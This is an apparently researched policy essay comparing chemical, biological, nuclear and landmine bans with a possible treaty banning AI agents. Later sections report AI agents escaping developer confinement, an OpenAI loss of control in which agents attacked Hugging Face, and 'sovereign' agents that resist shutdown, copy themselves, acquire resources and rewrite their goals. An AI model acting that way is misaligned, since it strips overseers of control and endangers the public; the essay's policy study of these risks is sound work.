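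In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said redrafting could not save it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence work and trade secrets. Both objections could be true, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a tiny sample can quickly become a large stock. Inspectors might therefore learn a lot about a company's methods without learning whether it was breaking the rules. Supporters of the protocol replied that imperfect inspection would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, but they did not go ahead without the Americans. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the BWC's review conference broke up without agreement.

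Members did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, an independent specialist who has followed such meetings for two decades, shows that the group had little time left by August. After the session, officials calculated that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, so one country can block the whole document, and members may then withdraw their consent to the parts they had accepted.

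Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, according to Guthrie, and the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. India wanted any verification to work in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties", the same principle it invoked against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies trade as a dispute that is particularly hard to resolve. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon.

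The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even success would be modest, because the draft would set up another group to discuss verification, and delegates still disagree about whether anything it produces could be binding. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted in a message to the December session that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

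### How equal the rules are in practice

Unlike the UN Security Council, the OPCW's Executive Council has no permanent seats or vetoes. Members serve two-year terms, each region has a quota, and important decisions need two-thirds of all 41 votes. The treaty reserves some seats within each region for the countries with the largest chemical industries, which nearly guarantees re-election for the United States and China. Russia had the same advantage, but in November 2023 its fellow members voted it off the council for the first time.

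Both conventions ultimately rely on the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. Under the CWC, members can suspend a violator's voting rights and recommend sanctions, but they must bring the gravest cases to the Council. The BWC provides for investigations only through a complaint to the Council.

In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed its ally Syria for chemical attacks. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and became the first country to ask the Security Council for an investigation under the BWC. UN officials said they knew of no such programme, and Russia's evidence was weak. Only China voted with Russia, leaving the proposal well short of the nine votes it needed. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other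 ten members abstained. Even if strong evidence had convinced every other member, the United States could still have vetoed an investigation of itself. RT's *МИД* (2026), a report from the Russian state broadcaster, quotes a diplomat who told a UN committee in October 2026 that Moscow was still waiting for American answers.

The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the CWC also allows the US president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty lets a host country protect secrets during an inspection, but not refuse the inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* accepts that the annexes, which contain detailed inspection rules, have the same legal force as the articles, so American officials could hardly argue that these rules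 are only guidelines.

This law has mattered little so far. OPCW teams regularly visit American plants, and there has been no challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one. The law's main effect may be to give other countries a precedent for refusing inspectors. Even with this exemption, the CWC gives outsiders far more access to American facilities than the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them to American warheads.

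### Violations of the chemical ban

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. UN and OPCW investigators found that Syrian government forces later dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, where more than 80 people died. In 2021, members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member.

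Inspectors had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for years but could not establish what was missing, because the government obstructed them until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW told its members that all of Syria's legal obligations still applied to the new government, and sent experts three times between March and June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). By spring 2026 they had visited 20 locations, collected 19 samples and received 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents (OPCW, 2026). Syria probably should have included at least two of the sites in its original declaration. There may be many more. A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that over a hundred other places might have played some part in the programme (transcript in Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

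Syria shows that inspectors can verify what a government declares and still miss much of what it has. But Syria is not a great power, and it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack, so Russia is a better test of whether the convention binds powerful states.

The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Just over five months later, somebody smeared a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He, his daughter and a police officer fell gravely ill, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised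 the operation. Russia denies any involvement and has never declared any Novichok.

Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020. OPCW laboratories found in his blood a nerve agent that closely resembled the Novichoks on the schedules but was not listed. The general purpose criterion still made it a banned weapon. Navalny survived the poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain believes a different poison killed him, and in July 2026 it imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories that it linked to that poison or to the Salisbury Novichok, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

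Together, these cases are strong evidence that Russia kept a small undeclared capability for assassination, but not that it kept an arsenal for war. The inspection system was built to count thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in bunkers, and it did so, but it missed an amount small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Dutch and German intelligence services later said that its use was widespread, and Ukraine called for an investigation in July 2025, according to a news digest from IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine collected at the front. Police may use CS against rioters, but the CWC forbids its use as a weapon of war. The OPCW did not identify who had used it, and Russia denies the charge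 and accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks. The finding about CS is solid, but the case against Russia over chloropicrin rests mainly on claims by governments that support Ukraine.

### The Soviet biological programme

The worst known violation of either treaty began soon after the BWC was signed. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, with the United States and Britain. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Estimates of the whole programme's staff, including those in its military laboratories, run as high as 60,000. Biopreparat's factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat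 who once managed the plant.

Other countries had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The truth came out mainly through insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed. American and Russian scientists then mapped the Sverdlovsk deaths and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

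Inspections might not have prevented all this. Soviet leaders hid the programme from many of their own officials, and they could have hidden parts of it from foreigners. They also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, which inspections in the United States might or might not have disproved. But when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they found chambers for testing explosive devices and learned of work on smallpox, even though their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and obstructed them throughout. Those few days revealed more about the programme than diplomacy under the treaty had in the previous sixteen years.

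The Soviet Union accepted the same ban on biological weapons as small states such as Luxembourg, and broke it on an industrial scale for nearly two decades. The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect. Under regular inspection, a programme with tens of thousands of staff would have been much harder to run than one that needed only a few grams of Novichok.

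## Why powerful states give up some weapons and keep others

The great powers have accepted equal bans on biological and chemical weapons but never on nuclear weapons. Four conditions explain most of the difference. A powerful state is more likely to accept a universal ban if the weapon is of little military use to it, if it can deter attacks by other means, if most people already find the weapon repugnant, and if inspectors can verify compliance without learning too many of the state's other secrets. AI agents meet none of these conditions well. But governments might value agents less if they feared losing control of them.

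### Nixon's decision on biological weapons

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War, and President Richard Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969. He renounced the weapons even for retaliation and had the army destroy its stocks. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. No treaty yet required either decision, and no other country offered anything in return.

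Tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown American scientists that biological weapons released from an aircraft could infect animals far downwind. But germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the side that released them, so commanders had little use for them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to end the programme, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

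Nixon also had a stronger deterrent in nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would use them if anyone attacked it with germs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons were cheap enough to give poor countries some of the destructive power that only rich ones could then afford, so the United States would benefit if nobody developed them.

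Public disgust made Nixon's decision easier. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

The Soviet Union also had a nuclear deterrent and was subject to the same taboo, but it kept its biological weapons programme throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons more useful than Nixon did. Because a weapon's military value is partly a matter of opinion, one government's decision to give it up may not persuade another to do the same.

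### The chemical accord of 1990

On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that their countries would stop making chemical weapons and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The accord never took effect because the CWC, which bans all stockpiles, replaced it.

Neither side was giving up much. Gas had caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War, and masks and suits protect trained troops. Many of the American weapons were old, and Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of them.

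Even so, Bush at first proposed that the United States keep 2% of its stockpile, about 500 tonnes, until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the convention. Other governments objected that this would let the strongest states keep weapons that everyone else had to give up. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand and promised that, once the convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. American forces had just defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any of their own.

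This is the closest precedent for an enforcer giving up a reserve it had wanted to keep. But Bush could still threaten a chemical attacker with nuclear weapons or overwhelming conventional force. A state that gave up its AI agents would need a comparable threat.

Inspection was also easier to accept than it had been earlier in the Cold War. Private companies own most Western chemical plants, which hold few military secrets, and Gorbachev had begun to admit foreigners to Soviet military sites. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests more generally that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

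### Why there is no universal nuclear ban

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. It tested its own bomb in 1949. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years but could not agree on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences in space.

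Nuclear weapons fail the first two conditions badly. They can deter an invasion by a much larger army, and no other weapon can replace them. If every nuclear power disarmed, one that had hidden ten bombs could threaten all the others.

The nuclear taboo applies mainly to use. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine states keep them, and none of the nine has joined the treaty that bans them. A taboo on use may not be enough to make states give up a weapon. The great powers also kept large stocks of chemical weapons for decades after the Geneva Protocol outlawed their use.

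Washington and Moscow abolished one class of nuclear weapon under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. Both countries still had bombers, submarines and longer-range missiles as substitutes. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it. In 2023, Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START, which capped long-range weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

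Some analysts doubt that agreements with hostile states are ever worth much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that such states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that the United States tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. The Soviet biological programme supports this view. Russia later destroyed its chemical stockpile, but that does not refute the view, because Russia may not have considered those weapons critical.

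### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rival states could both save money by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they rarely do so is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect anything at any time. States refuse because inspectors would also learn things useful in a war, such as which bases are poorly defended. A deal is possible only if some level of access would deter cheating without endangering the inspected state.

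Their model shows how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Suppose a state breaks the deal and tries to arm in secret. In each period it succeeds with probability λ, and everyone can then see the new weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the benefit the deal creates, which can be used to reward compliance, G is what the cheat gains by arming compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the cheat's expected loss from exposure, and the right side is its expected profit.

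With the made-up values S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.5, a state with a 10% chance of success per period will comply if the other side would detect at least 28% of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the other side must detect at least 69%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

A ban also needs closer monitoring than a cap. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country with advanced nuclear technology. If it may keep 100 bombs, hiding a few more makes little difference, but if every country has agreed to have none, a few hidden bombs could change the balance of power.

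How much access a state can safely give inspectors depends on what else they would see. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince other countries that he still had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on armies without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count.

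The trade-off helps explain why the CWC has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, since American officials rejected biological inspections partly to protect defence work and trade secrets. The trade-off does not explain Nixon's decision, because he gave up biological weapons without asking to inspect anyone. When a weapon is of little use, a government may not care much whether its rival cheats.

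### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

States can also leave a ban when their circumstances change. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026.

All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty. The war in Ukraine had shown how effectively minefields slow an advancing army. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that the country now plans to spend about €100 million on a million new ones, which Finnish factories should be producing by 2028.

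Ukraine remains a member but says it has "suspended" the treaty for the rest of the war. The treaty lets a country leave on six months' notice, but if that country is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Global Rift notes that Canada, the UN and legal experts all deny that a member can suspend the treaty instead.

The taboo on mines remained, but these governments decided that the threat of invasion mattered more. Most members have stayed in the mine treaty, and no country has ever left the chemical or biological weapons convention. Russia belongs to both conventions, so its neighbours cannot complain that only they are bound. Zaghloul sees a similar weakness in Finland's campaign for control of advanced AI, because other countries develop the leading models. In October, nine days after the news of the mine purchase, President Alexander Stubb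 and Norway's prime minister held a virtual meeting on that subject with leaders from 29 countries.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The closest recent test of whether the great powers would restrict AI agents ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Diplomats had spent the week discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs.

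ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. More than 100 states supported a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

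Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights (*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, Arete News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

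By Thursday evening the important words were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". During Friday night the majority made several concessions, including giving up its demand for a protocol and accepting an instrument that would contain both "binding and non-binding elements".

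Delegates considered a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group of experts drafting the text will recommend whether it should be binding.

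The consensus rule lets any party block a decision, so the majority could get a text only by weakening it until Russia stopped objecting. Løvold and other campaigners also accuse the United States of helping to weaken the text. But Løvold attributes the last objections only to Russia, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked negotiations by itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could also view it negatively.

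Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine treaty did after similar frustrations there. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, urged them to do so in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Russia could not veto a text negotiated that way, but it could refuse to sign it. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

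A universal ban on AI agents would require much more of states than the Geneva proposal, which covered only weapons and would have started negotiations without committing anyone to their result. Autonomous weapons also arouse more disgust than agents that book flights. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons, so it is unlikely to agree soon to give up agents altogether.

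### What Trump and Xi agreed

As diplomats in Geneva entered their last night of talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a much vaguer understanding between the United States and China. He told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had just met in Shenzhen, had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

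Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in two ways, one requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other only in major operations. Under the narrower version, an army could let AI agents choose individual targets once a general had approved the campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

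The understanding at least applies equally to both countries, and their leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But it requires neither side to give up much, since few commanders want a machine to start a war on its own. Both countries could still use agents for spying, hacking and planning.

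### How AI agents compare

| | Military value | Substitute | Taboo | Ease of safe inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low in American eyes, higher in Soviet ones | Nuclear weapons | Strong | Poor |
| Chemical weapons | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Strong | Fairly good |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None | Strong against use, weak against possession | Poor for a complete ban |
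| AI agents | High and probably rising | AI services with human staff, but slower | Weak | Probably poor |

Agents could help an army find weaknesses in enemy networks, analyse intelligence and plan operations at all hours. They also have great commercial value, which nerve gas never had. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, but that a country hoping to gain a lasting monopoly on powerful AI has no comparable reason to accept parity with its rivals.

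AI services are the most plausible substitute for autonomous agents. An analyst could ask a service to examine one network at a time and decide what to do after each answer. An army would lose little from a ban if this worked almost as well as an agent, but a rival that cheated could act while the analyst was still reading. A nuclear threat would not deter such cheating, because few people would believe that a government would fire a nuclear missile over an illegal agent stealing documents.

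Most people do not object to AI agents in general, and millions have chosen to use them. Widespread opposition to autonomous weapons might support a ban on letting agents kill, but it gives little support to a universal ban that would also cover tasks such as filling in tax forms.

Inspection would be hard. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and on how widely both sectors use it. A warship is easy to recognise and has few civilian counterparts, but an AI agent may run on the same chips as a translation service, in a building that also holds company secrets or intelligence files. An agent is also quick to set up, which in Coe and Vaynman's model increases the monitoring needed.

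### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

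Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and having democratic governments help companies coordinate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three agreements that Amodei thought rival governments might reach. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a "speed limit" on AI that can build better versions of itself would be harder still.

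Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Such a limit would let both sides keep their agents. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." This argument does not extend to a complete ban.

Anthropic also wanted a two-tier measure. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, urged the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". The government already does much of this. In November Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the best China could buy, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the limits on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad.

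In January 2026 Amodei had been much more pessimistic about restraint. Amodei argued then that authoritarian states would keep developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped, because AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. In the September essay Amodei asked for a slowdown rather than a halt, and so did not withdraw that argument. If the January argument is right, a universal ban would bind only the states that chose to obey it.

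Chinese commentators suspected a different motive. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Other analysts interviewed for the article called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only make it harder to govern AI.

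The Global Times chose analysts who share its government's view, but some Americans were suspicious too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. It is not unusual for governments to seek an advantage through arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main purposes of arms control, and finds that Nixon pursued more than one of them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

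A universal ban would address part of the Chinese complaint, because the United States would also have to stop running agents. But it would not give China equal access to chips, and Beijing could reasonably worry that if the ban collapsed, the country with more computing power would rebuild its agents faster.

### Fear of losing control

Supporters of a ban can reply that agents differ from most weapons because they might turn on their owner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents give a country a military advantage worth 10 units a year but carry a 5% annual risk of an accident that would do it 300 units of damage. The expected loss is 15 units a year, so the country would be better off without them. A very useful weapon could therefore still be a bad one to own. A rival's agents could cause the same accident, so the country would also have a reason to want its rival bound by the ban.

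Nixon's remark about uncontrollable consequences shows that fear of them can influence a president. But Nixon already thought biological weapons had little military value, so he had little reason to keep them. Soviet leaders knew that smallpox could spread back to their own people and developed it as a weapon anyway.

Nuclear history is also discouraging. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the technical failures and human errors that nearly caused nuclear attacks during the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. OpenAI's loss of control in July 2026 has so far led to lawsuits, investigations and better safeguards, but the great powers have not proposed giving up agents.

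Fear that agents will escape could also lead governments towards a two-tier regime, since it may seem sensible to leave agents with one or two careful holders. The United States proposed something similar in 1946, when it sought to put atomic energy under a single authority. Washington and Beijing would favour a universal ban only if each distrusted its own agents as well as the other's. A serious accident might convince both, but each might instead blame the other's carelessness and decide that its own agents were safe.

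## What a ban on AI agents would prohibit

Whether the great powers could accept a ban on AI agents depends on which agents it covers. The United States and China would give up very little under a treaty against agents that nobody can switch off, but a treaty against every agent that writes its own code would outlaw tools that many of their companies use daily. Four published proposals suggest which agents to ban, although only the one on superintelligence comes with a draft treaty.

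### Why agents are hard to define

The same AI model can be a service or an agent depending on the software around it, whereas sarin is the same substance in any container. Liu (2026) calls this software the harness in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University. Besides the loop and the tools, the harness includes the model's memory and the permissions that determine, for example, whether the model can spend money without approval.

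The harness also affects how capable an agent is. Liu cites a test in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of programming problems on its own but 95.1% when a harness let it work in repeated passes. GPT-3.5 with the harness outperformed the more advanced GPT-4 without one. Liu concludes that evaluators should judge a model and its harness together.

A ban on models would also take away services, and a ban on harnesses would be hard to enforce because harnesses are easy to write and delete. Aguirre (2025) warns in *Keep the Future Human* that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent, so treaty drafters may not be able to rely on models that work only as services.

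A ban could also define agents by how closely people supervise them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer only watches it. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company could sell the same model at all five levels. A treaty could forbid agents that leave people as observers, but an owner could evade it with a script that approves every request.

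### Agents that sustain themselves

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the narrowest definition in its autumn 2026 report *Sovereign Agents*. A sovereign agent operates outside human control and pursues "open-ended, evolving survival", according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary written by an AI agent that runs a blog. The report distinguishes it from a "persistent" agent, which is also outside human control but has a fixed goal. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) described the worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

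An agent is minimally sovereign if it can keep itself running on computers it has secured and change its own goals. The report lists five more capabilities that would make such an agent harder to stop: acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

An AI agent might sell translations, rent servers with the money and copy itself to a new server whenever a hosting company closes its account. It is persistent if it only ever tries to sell translations, and sovereign if it revises its goals to survive and turns to fraud because fraud pays better.

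*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation. It suggests that people might release such an agent on purpose, for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and that the agent could keep running after its creators lost interest or disappeared.

A ban on sovereign agents would clearly cover a deliberate release, but it would miss the accidents that have happened so far. Besides the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Hermes mentions an escape at Google DeepMind and reported escapes at the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. These agents had limited goals, so they were at most persistent, not sovereign.

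Drafters could extend the ban to persistent agents, but they would then have to say when an agent is outside human control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have to act without a usable shared understanding of what "loss of control" means. Governments might disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's failure to notice the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control or poor supervision.

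A treaty cannot punish an agent, so its duties have to fall on people. The think tank's recommendations, as Hermes describes them, also place duties on people and do not include a ban on agents. Developers would test for sovereign capabilities and build isolated test sites and kill switches. Lawmakers would require companies to report incidents, and Congress would make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. The report also recommends a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, in which Microsoft and other companies worked together in 2009 against a worm that had infected millions of computers.

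All this assumes that ordinary agents stay legal. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), written for US officials, calls agents "poised to transform American productivity".

Some people think that even this narrow ban would fail. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay, argues that self-sustaining AI is inevitable and that no regulation will solve the problem, and suggests that people might instead need more freely downloadable models to defend themselves. A law can be worth having even if some people break it, because it may deter most companies and delay the rest. But that argument is weaker here than for laws against most crimes, because a single agent that nobody can stop might do lasting damage.

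### Fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) argues against a broader class of systems. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", and places them at the top of a five-level scale.

| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
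|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | People |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | People decide how each function works, the system decides when to use it |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | People decide what the functions do, the system decides how to run them |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist, the system decides which to use, when and how |
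| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each level because people give up more control. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that its developers never foresaw.

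They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case shows why people should check a machine before it starts a war, but it has little bearing on whether an agent should be free to write a payroll program.

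Supporters of full autonomy say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or that highly capable autonomous AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, and find "no clear benefit" in giving it up completely. They prefer semi-autonomous systems.

The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" is hard to apply. The scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include OpenAI's Codex and other popular coding agents. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, finds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The scale and the survey can both be right only if "fully autonomous" means more than writing and running code.

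If constraints count when classifying an agent, a coding agent confined to an isolated computer is only semi-autonomous. But OpenAI had also meant to confine the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Under this reading, those agents would have been legal until they broke out, which is too late for a ban to help. The stricter reading, based on the scale alone, would have banned them from the start, along with nearly every other coding agent.

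Even under the stricter reading, a multi-step agent that cannot write code but has a ready-made hacking tool and access to a bank account would be legal.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are strong in three properties at once:

- **Autonomy:** the system performs tasks of many steps, or takes complex actions in the real world, without much supervision. Driverless cars and financial trading bots qualify.
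- **Generality:** it can do many kinds of work, including tasks its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies.

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) or stays under guaranteed human control. For example, a driverless car is autonomous but can do little besides drive, and AlphaFold is very good at one job but takes no actions.

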